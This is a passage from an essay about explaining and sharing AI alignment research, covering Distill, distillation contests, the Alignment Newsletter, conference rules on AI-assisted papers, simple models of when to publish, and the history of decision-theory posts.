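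Readers also complained about the word "distillation". One asked why alignment researchers couldn't say "writing", "teaching" or "explaining" like everyone else. Another, who was offering to pay for such work, thought the metaphor was backwards because they could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the steps were then too large for most people, who needed something more like "dilution & blending". The table above fits that description, since it takes up more room than Garrabrant's definition.

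These objections show that the boundary between research and distillation is blurred, but there is still a case for specialists, just as laboratories hire programmers even though many scientists write their own software. The more serious problem is that people good enough to do the job may not stay in it.

### A journal, a contest and some paid fellowships

Olah and Carter thought distillers were scarce mainly because nobody supported them. They had no career path, few places to learn and little credit, since other researchers didn't regard explanation as a real contribution. The journal Distill was an attempt to supply that credit. Its founders reasoned that universities would reward people for explanations and interactive articles if a proper journal published them.

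Distill's editors (2021) no longer believed this when they suspended the journal that July. They had found that more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones remained unmoved. They also concluded that authors were held back by the amount of work and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills each article needed, rather than by the lack of a venue.

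Volunteer editors had made up much of the shortfall. For some early articles they spent more than 50 hours improving diagrams and prose, about as much work as writing a short article. They found it hard to coach an author for weeks and then decide whether to reject the article. An editor who had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship could no longer judge the work independently. Critics also saw articles by editors as a kind of corruption, so the editors held back several that they thought readers would value. Several volunteers burned out. The hiatus was to last a year but could be extended indefinitely. Oderinwale (2025) noted in *Distilling Research at Scale* that Distill still had no successor.

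Distill's failure as an institution is better evidence about credit than about money, because a volunteer journal couldn't provide the reliable jobs that Olah and Carter had also wanted for distillers. The editors' account is an insider's judgement, not an experiment, but they had good reason to hope for the opposite conclusion.

Wentworth's post prompted a lot of activity, much of it aimed at students. In April 2022 a student effective altruism group at Berkeley published *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022), which announced a contest with prizes of up to $2,500 for distillations of alignment posts, papers and research agendas. The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities. Five judges who worked in alignment scored the entries on understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility. Two judges scored each entry, and both rated 19 of the entries above average. First prize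 went to a distillation of one of Wentworth's research programmes.

The organiser and helpers spent roughly 130 to 150 hours on the contest, or about three hours per entry. The organiser justified that time mainly by the people the contest might bring into the field. Most of the Berkeley entrants had no previous contact with the group, and the winner seemed to be at about the right level for MATS. The evidence that the entries helped readers was much weaker. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, and a couple of other people found them useful.

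A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* thought some of the resulting distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and admitted flinching at the word "distillation" in a title. Beginners naturally learn by writing explanations, so the wave of projects lowered the average quality of what people published. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, while contests and training exercises had mostly produced distillations. This seems right, though the same wave also produced Wache's post. The contest worked better as a talent search than as a source of explanations, and people who find talent in alignment usually steer it towards research.

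AISafety.info came closer to hiring distillers. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, started the site as an interactive list of questions and answers. Its organisers planned a three-month paid fellowship for up to five writers. Replying to a question about *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, they said that two earlier writing contests, unlike the fellowship, had no clear outlet for their entries. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* (2023) gives the second round's pay as $2,500 a month for full-time work, so five fellows would have cost $37,500 for three months. The site was then getting about 20,000 visitors a month, which the team considered low. That is still far more people than work in the field, and it suits the fellows' writing, which was mostly short answers for newcomers rather than work to make one difficult theory usable by the 20 people who might extend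 it.

### Keeping up with a growing literature

The Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in 2018, reached working researchers more directly. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah (2021) distinguished two kinds of summary. "Advertisements" state a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to read it. "Explanations" also give the key insights, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers don't need the paper. Over three years Shah wrote fewer advertisements and more explanations, and sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic.

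The statistics fit that change. Between Shah's one-year and three-year reports, the number of subscribers rose from 889 to 2,443, and the number who opened a typical issue rose from about 450 to 950. The share who clicked through to an original fell from between 10 and 15 per cent to 4 per cent. If those are shares of all subscribers, about 100 people clicked in both periods, although twice as many opened the newsletter. Shah suggested that better explanations had reduced the need to click, but also that there were fewer items and that many subscribers had lost interest. We therefore can't conclude from the figures that readers understood more.

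The Alignment Newsletter depended heavily on Shah. Six new contributors helped restore the weekly schedule and wrote a fair number of good summaries. But by 2021 more than half of the nine people who could in theory contribute had stopped, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah asked new volunteers to commit in advance to writing about 20 summaries. Shah had also become more selective, and warned readers that the choice of papers reflected one person's view of alignment and was no longer as good an overview of the field. After a later gap of several months, Shah apologised to readers for having been busy and "a bit tired of writing it", and could not promise to publish weekly again.

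Arb Research's annual review takes the opposite approach, with wide coverage and little explanation. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its compilers collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. They recorded standing critiques and abandoned projects as well as active work. They wanted to help readers find out "who to talk to for actual information", so they know that the review is a directory and that someone else still has to do the explaining. One of them mentioned plans to update it continuously after the team had rested.

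### Language models as explainers

A language model can now do much of what Wentworth wanted from an adjunct distiller. It can read a proof, propose examples, draft an explanation for a particular reader and answer questions about it. Oderinwale observed that each Distill article had needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert, and proposed reusable diagrams to reduce the work. Models can now write the code for a new interactive diagram in minutes, so the subject specialist is the one who remains scarce. The specialist's job shifts from writing drafts to checking them, which takes discipline because the errors in a fluent draft are as well written as the rest.

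AISafety.info already has an AI explainer. According to *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches a selected collection of articles for passages relevant to a question, then shows a language model's summary of them with links to the sources. The team warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and advises readers to check the links. That advice works well for a wrong date or title but badly for a misleading account of a theorem, since a reader who could check that against the original would hardly need the chatbot. Even errors that are easy to check can be missed, as nobody caught the invented titles that AE Studio found in Arb Research's review until after publication.

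Nobody seems to have tested AI-written explanations of alignment research the way Thompson and Hanley tested encyclopedia articles on chemistry. A useful trial would give some researchers an original paper, others a human distillation and others an AI-written one, then ask all of them to solve a new problem using the paper's idea and to find a flaw planted in the argument. Asking readers which version was clearest would mostly measure fluency, and models write very fluently.

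Now that text is easy to generate, a clear paper is also weaker evidence that its author understands the result. It used to be hard to write one without that understanding. In theoretical computer science, AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The program committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, gave this as the reason for new rules for its 2027 meeting. The committee feared a flood of mediocre papers, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

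Submissions to some computer science conferences have risen sharply. STOC received about 800 in each of the two years before 2027. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and the public list had 1,665 in November 2026. The committee also reported that the machine learning conference ICLR had received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

STOC 2027 allows each author at most five papers. Authors must give their names and post their papers publicly, partly so that they submit finished work and partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaking confidentiality. Authors may also use AI if they disclose substantive use. The call for papers gives substantial weight to exposition. Authors must present the main ideas within the first 10 to 12 pages, and the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. These rules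 will help readers, but they no longer do much to identify authors who understand their results, since a model can tidy up the prose.

For that purpose the STOC committee requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it is evaluating the paper and not the video.

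Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The theorists could manage that, but at ICLR, 60,000 talks of 20 minutes would last 20,000 hours. The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody interrupts with questions. Ten minutes of live questions would reveal more, but somebody would have to schedule them.

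Other conferences have made different choices. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text for its 2026 meeting. For 2027, authors may use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Disclosure shows readers that a model helped, but not whether the author could have managed without it. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are still asking their community what to do. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*, which closes in January 2027, includes a question about whether spreading "scientific results and understanding" should remain a priority.

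## When it is rational to explain less

Posting a rough note and going straight on to the next problem may be a good decision for an alignment researcher but a bad one for the field, because most of the harm falls on other people, as it does with pollution.

Explaining less can also be right for the field, since the idea may have only a handful of readers or the author may soon drop it. The author's gain from doing so is therefore separate from the field's, even for results that nobody thinks dangerous to publish.

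### Why authors stop early

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter argue that researchers explain badly mainly because time spent explaining is time away from new results, and researchers don't find the exchange worthwhile. They grant that some explain badly on purpose, to make their work look difficult, to hide that it is dull or that nobody can reproduce it, or to keep competitors from catching up. But in their experience, most good researchers don't care much about any of this.

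Authors' own accounts fit this. Wentworth reported the two-month delay in *Call For Distillers*, and Thurston described a "huge expansion factor" between the way he encoded an idea in his own mind and anything he could convey to someone else. He had taught himself much of his mathematics, so other mathematicians lacked many of the concepts he used most freely. An author like this has to do a lot of extra work to be clear, however good their motives are.

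Olah and Carter were judging from researchers they knew, and they allowed that other fields might be different or that they might not be cynical enough. Rivalry does seem to matter elsewhere. *Sharing in Science*, in American Scientist, describes a survey of academic scientists in which 68 per cent called themselves "very willing" to share with other academics. Yet 51 per cent agreed at least somewhat that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. About 30 per cent had withheld unpublished results from other academics at least once in the previous three years. Of those, 67 per cent said that protecting their own ability to publish was a very important reason, and 75 per cent said the same of protecting their students' ability.

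Withholding a result differs from explaining it badly, and a survey of other sciences can't establish what motivates alignment researchers. But the remedy depends on why an author explains too little. Paying for a month of writing time would help an author who is too busy to explain, but not one who is afraid of being overtaken.

The earlier cost formula can show how much harm this does. In that illustration, a reader needs *c*/*a* hours to understand an explanation that took *a* hours to write. Suppose that authors count only a share *f* of the time they save their readers. Each then tries to minimise

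*a* + *f*(N − 1)*c*/*a*,

and so spends √(*f*(N − 1)*c*) hours explaining. The readers still bear the full cost of whatever the author leaves unexplained. With *c* at 100 and 101 researchers who all read one another, the results are as follows.

| Share of readers' savings that authors count | Hours explaining | Hours reading everyone | Total per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 100 | 200 |
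| A quarter | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 4 per cent | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| 1 per cent | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

An author who weights readers' time at 4 per cent treats an hour of it as worth less than two and a half minutes of their own. If everyone in such a field explained their work properly, each researcher would save a net 320 hours. But a researcher who did so alone would spend 80 extra hours, save 100 colleagues four hours each and get none of those 400 hours back.

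In the table, authors who count only a quarter of their readers' savings bring the total to within 25 per cent of the best possible, and that percentage is the same for any number of readers. So a field gains most by changing the habits of authors who hardly think about their readers, and it doesn't need authors to be selfless.

Several things can raise *f*. Writing may improve the author's own understanding, readers may send useful comments, and a clear paper may build its author's reputation. Many alignment researchers also took up the subject because they want the problem solved, whether by them or by someone else. A researcher who cared only about that would count readers' time in full, so their interests would match the field's. They could still misjudge what the field needs, because the value of the next discovery is easier to imagine than the afternoons lost by 40 strangers.

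### What credit pays for

Scientists credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton, who studied this priority rule, found scientists worrying about priority as early as Galileo. In 1610, as Heesen recounts in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), Galileo reported in an anagram that Saturn was a "triple star". The anagram was about as illegible as a publication can be, but it secured him the credit because he could later use it to prove he had seen this first, and it didn't help any rival in the meantime.

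A terse paper can establish priority as firmly as a clear one. An early paper can also attract more citations. The physicist Mark Newman compared citation records with theoretical predictions in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008), and concluded that in some areas an author who wants citations should write the first paper rather than the best one. He found no such advantage in other areas, and even where the advantage was strong, a few later papers attracted a lot of attention.

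Thurston thought that mathematicians' preoccupation with "theorem-credits" slowed mathematics down. He compared mathematics to soccer, in which one or two players score the goals but nobody judges the others only by whether they scored. He wrote that if one person could prove every theorem in an area, the theorems would be wasted unless other people learned them.

Wanting credit might even discourage researchers from publishing a result that is only a step towards a bigger one. In the summer of 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out the principle of the laser but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. According to Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, this made them famous and protected them from Gordon Gould, who filed a similar application months later and lost. It also gave their competitors crucial help and set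 off a race among American laboratories, which Theodore Maiman won by building the first working laser in May 1960. The world probably got the laser sooner because Schawlow and Townes published, but they might have built it themselves if they had kept quiet.

Boyer used a mathematical model to work out when a selfish scientist should publish an intermediate step. Two researchers work through a series of steps in a fixed order, and in each period both have the same chance of completing their next one. The first to publish a step gets its whole reward, but publishing also lets the other researcher catch up. If all the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, even a selfish researcher does better by publishing each step as soon as it is done than by saving them all for the end.

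Secrecy is rational when the next step is worth much more than the one just finished. Suppose that A has finished a step worth *v*₁, B has not, and the next step is worth *v*₂. If A publishes, A collects *v*₁ and has an even chance of *v*₂. If A keeps quiet, and the steps are hard enough for ties to be rare, A has an even chance of finishing the next step before B finishes this one, and then collects both rewards. Otherwise B publishes first and takes *v*₁, and each then has an even chance of *v*₂. Keeping quiet therefore raises A's chance of *v*₂ from a half to three quarters but lowers A's chance of *v*₁ from certainty to a half. It is better for A if a quarter of *v*₂ is more than half of *v*₁, so *v*₂ must be more than twice *v*₁. Boyer's exact threshold is (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) times *v*₁, or 2.1 times when *p* is 0.1. Secrecy is also rational when the two steps are equally rewarded but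 the next is about twice as easy.

Heesen extended the argument to any number of researchers working at different speeds. They all do best by sharing each step immediately, provided that no later step earns more credit relative to its difficulty than an earlier one. In one of Heesen's examples, two researchers compete for 32 units of credit, and one works three times as fast as the other. If both share, the faster one can expect 24 units. If the faster one hides the first step while the rival shares, the expected credit falls to 23.25. Heesen concedes that credit often doesn't follow difficulty, and that the person who finishes the last step and "puts it all together" may get much of the credit.

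In these models, selfish researchers have a reason to publish but no reason to explain their work. Boyer leaves out the effort of writing, and in both models a publication helps competitors equally whether it is clear or cryptic. In practice, a cryptic publication can earn its author the credit while helping competitors very little, which is what a selfish author would want.

Credit also gives researchers little reason to share work that is too small to publish. Heesen notes that more than 90 per cent of scientists recognise a norm of sharing their findings, but that they share far less often when the material is too minor or too detailed for a paper. In alignment, such material includes failed training runs, discarded definitions and the intuition behind a proof. Heesen proposes giving credit for smaller contributions. The AI Alignment Forum partly does this by accepting rough ideas, but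 readers have few ways to reward an author for rewriting an old post to make it clearer.

### A worked decision

Even authors who wanted only what was best for the field would have to decide which ideas to write up. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they could choose.

A full write-up would take 40 hours of a researcher's time, equivalent to 120 reader-hours if the researcher's hour is worth three of a typical reader's. If the idea lasts, thirty readers would save eight hours each, or 240 hours in all. The researcher should write it up if the idea has a 70 per cent chance of lasting, because the expected saving of 168 hours exceeds 120, but should wait if the chance is 30 per cent, because the expected saving is then only 72 hours.

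Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a reader of the write-up will find a serious mistake and save the equivalent of 500 hours of misdirected work. That adds 50 hours to the expected gain. Even the idea with a 30 per cent chance of lasting then has an expected gain of 122 hours, two more than the write-up takes, so the researcher should write it up after all. That margin is far too small to trust when every figure is a guess. But with the possibility of criticism included, an idea needs only a 29 per cent chance of lasting to justify a write-up, down from 50 per cent.

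The value of the author's time also makes a big difference. If an author's hour were worth only one reader's hour, the write-up would count as 40 reader-hours of work and would be worth doing at a 30 per cent chance even without the critic. Researchers who think their time is too valuable for writing should check how much of the decision depends on that belief. An author who counted only 4 per cent of the time saved for other people would see less than seven hours of benefit in even the best of these cases, and so would never write anything up.

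So far, the comparison has been between writing now and never writing. The researcher can also wait to see whether the idea lasts and write it up only if it does. If readers lose nothing from the delay, the net gains in reader-hours are as follows.

| Chance that the idea lasts | Write up now | Wait, then write up only if it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 48 | 84 |
| 30 per cent | −48 | 36 |
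| 30 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of a useful critic | 2 | 36 |

Waiting is better in every row because the researcher never spends 40 hours on an idea that fails. But delay usually does some harm, because some readers will already have struggled through the rough version or repeated the work, and the author will have forgotten details. In the 70 per cent case, writing now is better if waiting would reduce the readers' savings by more than about a fifth.

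The researcher can get some of the benefit of both by posting a short note now. Suppose the note takes four hours, which subtracts 12, and is half as likely as a full write-up to bring in the useful critic, a chance worth 25. In the last row of the table, posting the note and then waiting is worth 49, more than either of the other choices. But an anagram like Galileo's wouldn't work, because the note has to be clear enough for a critic to find the mistake.

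### When waiting is justified

Researchers often give one of four reasons for putting off an explanation: the idea is still changing, few people could follow it, time is short, or the work has to proceed one step at a time. Each is sometimes a good reason, but justifies less delay than it seems to. MIRI's researchers weighed some of these reasons when they stopped publishing by default in 2018.

**The idea is still changing.** A careful explanation of a definition is wasted if the author replaces the definition a week later. Olah and Carter think it natural for young ideas to go through a stage of research debt, as early prototypes do in engineering. They object to researchers putting the young idea in a paper and abandoning it there. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the author is likely to come back, and most authors will have a more exciting problem by then. Criticism is also most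 useful while an idea is changing, because the author can still act on it easily. The author therefore has a reason to postpone the diagrams and polished examples, but not to postpone telling people what the idea is.

An idea has probably settled enough to write down if the author has recently explained it to several people in much the same way. If each conversation has changed the central claim, talking to people is still more useful than writing it up.

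**Few people could follow the idea.** In the worked example, an idea with a 70 per cent chance of lasting needs at least 22 readers to justify the effort of a full write-up. If it has only eight close readers, its author could probably help them with less effort in a long call. Mathematicians often rely on such conversations. When Thurston doubted an idea that had no written proof, he found he could ask people, who could explain it or send him to someone else who could.

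Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, the mathematicians whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, were less happy with this arrangement. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they agreed that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. But they said that a mathematician as extraordinarily powerful as Thurston might get all the understanding he needed through informal channels, and warned him against assuming that others could. Their objection applies to alignment too, because the researchers best placed to decide that a conversation is enough are usually the ones everybody is willing to talk to.

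The number of people able to follow an idea can also change. When Thurston began to apply hyperbolic geometry to three-dimensional spaces, his approach went against 30 years of work in topology, and it took topologists a while to understand what his conjecture meant. "The infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community," he wrote. His lecture notes helped create readers who could follow him, but he would have seen no point in writing them if he had counted only the people who already could. An alignment researcher in the same position should count everyone who could follow the idea after reading a good explanation, not only those who can follow it today.

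**Time is short.** Researchers who expect very powerful AI systems within a few years may feel they can't spare a month for writing. A short timeline does make an explanation less valuable, because fewer people will have time to read and use it. But it also makes it more important to get help, and people need to understand the work to help with it.

Suppose that a new method needs another 60 weeks of work for one person, that the work can be divided freely, and that the deadline is in 20 weeks, so the discoverer can't finish alone. If the discoverer takes two weeks to explain the method and five colleagues then take a week to learn it, the six of them can finish ten weeks later, 13 weeks from the start. Under these assumptions, sharing is faster whenever the remaining work would take one person more than about four weeks. The deadline is a reason to work alone only if it will arrive before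 anyone else could learn the method and do something useful with it.

More than 1,000 scientists in at least 19 countries worked on the Human Genome Project, and they agreed to release each stretch of genetic sequence within 24 hours of discovering it. They were also racing a private company, Celera, which kept its data to itself. Publishing so quickly was easy because every biologist already knew how to read a sequence. Under the same policy, alignment researchers would have to spend much longer explaining what they shared.

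Boyer's model also gives little reason to withhold results as a deadline approaches. One version ends on a fixed date, such as the closing date for a job application. If the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, a selfish researcher does better by publishing each one immediately, however few periods remain. This is also better for science, because it stops the other researcher from working on a step that is already complete.

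**Extra people can help even when the work has to proceed one step at a time.** Suppose nobody can start on the third lemma before somebody proves the second. Boyer's researchers face this situation, and immediate publication still speeds them up, because research is partly luck and two people trying the same step will usually finish it sooner than one.

How much sooner the next step gets done depends on who the second person is. In Heesen's model, the rates at which researchers complete a step add together. Suppose that the next step would take its discoverer 12 weeks on average, and that the only other person who could try it works a third as fast. Together they would average nine weeks, saving three. If explaining the previous step would take the discoverer two weeks, it is worth doing, but if it would take four, the discoverer should carry on alone. This assumes that the two would try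 different things, since a colleague who would make the same attempts in the same order, only more slowly, would save no time.

When work has to be done in sequence, an author therefore has a fairly good reason to delay explaining it if they are far ahead of everyone else and the explanation would take long. Some of the more mathematical work in alignment fits this description well, but most experimental work doesn't, because once somebody has found a way to detect deception in one language model, for example, a dozen teams can try it on other models at the same time.

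### A contest with and without secrecy

Boudreau and Lakhani (2014) ran a field experiment, reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, to test whether early sharing helps under a short deadline. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest website, and gave them all two weeks to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Each program had to identify the gene segments that made up 100,000 genetic sequences, as quickly and accurately as possible, and a computer scored every submission. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by their past results, then went down the ranking three people at a time, randomly assigning one to each of three groups.

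In the closed group, participants could see one another's scores but not one another's code. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as it was submitted. A mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. The closed and open groups each had $1,000 a week in prize money. In the closed group, all of it went to the people who wrote the five best programs. In the open group, the winners received half, and the other half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

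| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness discouraged people from taking part. Participants in the open group also reported working less, an average of 10.0 hours against 14.1 in the closed group, though only 60 per cent of all participants answered that question. The open group therefore worked roughly half as many hours in total as the closed group, but still produced a much better winning program. Almost all of its active members studied other people's code, and those who did looked at an average of 34 programs each.

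The benefit went mainly to the stronger competitors. In *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, Boudreau and Lakhani reported that openness raised average performance, but the median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the closed group. Evidently, not everyone who could read a good program could improve on it, and nobody in the contest had to explain how their code worked.

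To measure variety, three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination of techniques as one approach. The closed group tried 27 approaches in 319 submissions, and the open group tried 19 in 99. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that some of the difference in variety must come from the difference in effort. But the open group's submissions were more concentrated on a few approaches, and all of them used an approach whose best score anywhere in the contest was above the median. The open group's scores also rose together as its members built on the leading programs, while individual scores in the closed group went up and down with no common pattern.

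Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, and they warn that the open group's better performance may not carry over to other problems. If the best early approach to a problem leads to a dead end, everyone in an open group might follow it. They suggest that early disclosure suits problems for which people already know the right general approach, and that secrecy until the end suits problems that call for wide experimentation.

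Alignment looks more like a problem that needs wide experimentation. Its researchers disagree about which of some 70 agendas is worth pursuing, and they have no automatic score for ranking their progress. Without one, a group that shares everything early could converge on the most persuasive approach rather than the best. Sharing also took no extra work in the contest, because participants' code appeared on the screen. So the experiment is better evidence about when to disclose a result than about how much time to spend explaining it.

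The mixed group may be the most useful comparison for alignment. Its members tried almost as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score of the three groups. Research groups could copy this by working separately until each has given its own approach a fair trial, then explaining what they found well enough for the others to use it. Sharing results this way takes far more work in alignment than it did on TopCoder, where the organisers only had to make the code visible.

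## Informal and unpublished alignment work before 2018

Early alignment researchers usually shared their ideas quickly and explained them later, if at all. Between 2000, when the Singularity Institute began, and 2018, when the AI Alignment Forum opened, they put most of their thinking into web essays, mailing lists, blog posts and private documents, and never wrote down a good deal of the rest.

### From web essays to a forum

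Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, published its first long works on the web, including *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004. ("Friendly AI" was the institute's name for what researchers now call aligned AI.) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes giving a powerful AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. Philosophers had discussed such questions for centuries, but the essay contains no citations. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, pointed this out in the exchange *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (2012).

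Much of the discussion took place on mailing lists. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows how scattered one person's work could be. Dai, an independent researcher, started threads on the futurist list Extropians from 1997 to 2003 and on SL4, a list about superhuman AI, from 2002 to 2008. Dai then moved to LessWrong in 2009.

Other ideas came out of workshops and personal blogs. Paul Christiano, who became one of the field's leading researchers, developed many of his proposals on a blog. In October 2013, he was still extending a result on probability and mathematical logic from a November 2012 workshop, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI was 13 years old at the time of that conversation, in which Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

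### Eight years of decision theory

By 2009 Yudkowsky had often mentioned a "timeless decision theory" without publishing it. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, and on 13 August posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), built partly from other people's forum comments. One reader asked how anybody was supposed to understand all the references to an unpublished theory, and what the people using its name thought they were talking about.

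Dai's theory, later called updateless decision theory, is meant for agents whose choices somebody else can predict. In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. After tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads seems to gain nothing by paying. But Dai's agent pays, because an agent that always pays ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while one that always refuses has $100 either way.

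Dai also complained that Yudkowsky could have said earlier that his theory was mainly about uncertainty over logical facts, which "would have saved people a lot of time". Yudkowsky answered on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He asked readers to imagine two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees the answer on Mars knows what the one on Venus shows, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of every copy and simulation of its own reasoning.

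Yudkowsky described the post as a list of ideas from which someone with the right background could recreate the theory. He thought explaining it properly would take a short book, and he wasn't sure that writing one was the best use of his time.

Even this list was clear enough for a reader to find a limit to the theory. The reader imagined sending an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma against AIs that already use timeless decision theory and know how the newcomer works. Two cooperators get 5 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If the newcomer also uses timeless decision theory, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. If it instead uses causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, it defects and gets 6, because the others still cooperate. They can't tell whether they are facing the newcomer or one another and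 consider the two equally likely, so they average 2.5 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Yudkowsky replied that the game fell outside the class of problems his claim covered, but he found it interesting and admitted that several related questions were open.

Dai's theory also changed after publication. In February 2010 Dai posted a correction, under which the agent chooses a complete plan, covering every input it might receive, instead of choosing each output separately. Other people kept trying to explain the theory. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) was one of at least two such posts that year, and a ten-part series began as late as 2024. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated the corrected version formally. The agent picks the plan *f* with the highest value of

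EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely the agent thinks that history is if it follows *f*. In the coin example, the plan of paying scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100. McAllister's only references are two of Dai's forum posts.

Yudkowsky wrote a much longer account of timeless decision theory in 2010. But he and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, didn't present a closely related theory, functional decision theory, in a paper for academic philosophers until 2017. Critics could then attack a definite premise. *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects the claim that a way of behaving is rational if it turns out well for the agent, using a case in which people can see the money in two boxes. Taking both guarantees an extra $1,000, but a predictor has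 arranged the money so that most people who take only one box leave with $1 million.

The delay had some benefit, since Dai might never have written a separate theory if Yudkowsky had published first. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Dai and another LessWrong member might have solved a problem his own theory left open. Similarly, in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, people who couldn't read the leading solution tried something different. But Dai could also have developed a separate theory by disagreeing with a two-page summary of Yudkowsky's, and nobody would have had to guess what Yudkowsky's theory said.

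### A theorem and a checklist

Andrew Critch's work at MIRI is an example of a much less harmful kind of delay. He studied programs that can read each other's code and that cooperate if they can prove the other will cooperate too. A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 makes this possible for idealised programs with unlimited time, despite the apparent circularity. Critch extended the theorem to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. He released a preprint in 2016, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019, and MIRI announced the publication in late 2020. Throughout those years, logicians could check the proof themselves and lacked only the assurance that referees had checked it.

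Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, drafted in 2017, was harder to do without. It sets out what an organisation would need before anyone should trust it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI meanwhile published a one-sentence list of the requirements, which included secure operations, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. MIRI added that no existing project met all of them and that it planned to say more. An AI company could learn from this that it fell short, but not on which requirements or by how much.

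MIRI's staff tried several times to revise the draft and were never happy with the result. In 2022 they released it almost unedited, with reminders that it dated from 2017. Readers could have had nearly the same document five years earlier. By 2022, MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, also had more time to share their views because they had stopped concentrating on alignment research.

| Work | First written version | Later version | Gap | What others could do in between |
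|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless decision theory | Summary post, 2009 | Academic paper on a successor theory, 2017 | 8 years | Reconstruct the theory and find counterexamples, with a long manuscript to help from 2010 |
| Updateless decision theory | Forum post, 2009 | McAllister's formal statement, 2011 | 2 years | Use and correct the theory, after working out the details |
| Critch's theorem | Preprint, 2016 | Journal article, 2019 | 3 years | Check the proof and build on it |
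| *Six Dimensions* | Private draft, 2017 | Public release, 2022 | 5 years | Read a list of headings |

The length of the delay is a poor guide to how much harm it did. Critch's readers waited longer than McAllister's but already had a complete proof. Readers were worst off when they knew an idea existed but couldn't see it, as with timeless decision theory before August 2009 and *Six Dimensions* until 2022.

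### The case for posts and conversations

In March 2011, Muehlhauser argued that the institute should publish in mainstream journals because articles would make it more credible, attract donors and researchers, and save its staff from answering the same questions repeatedly. He changed his mind a month later, after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area and talking to the people there.

Soon after his appointment in late 2011, Muehlhauser described the drawbacks of publishing in journals in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. He said that journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, and that far more people read the blog posts and preprints. Authors also spent dozens of hours adjusting sentences after they had written down the important ideas, and reviewers tended to dislike anything that sounded strange.

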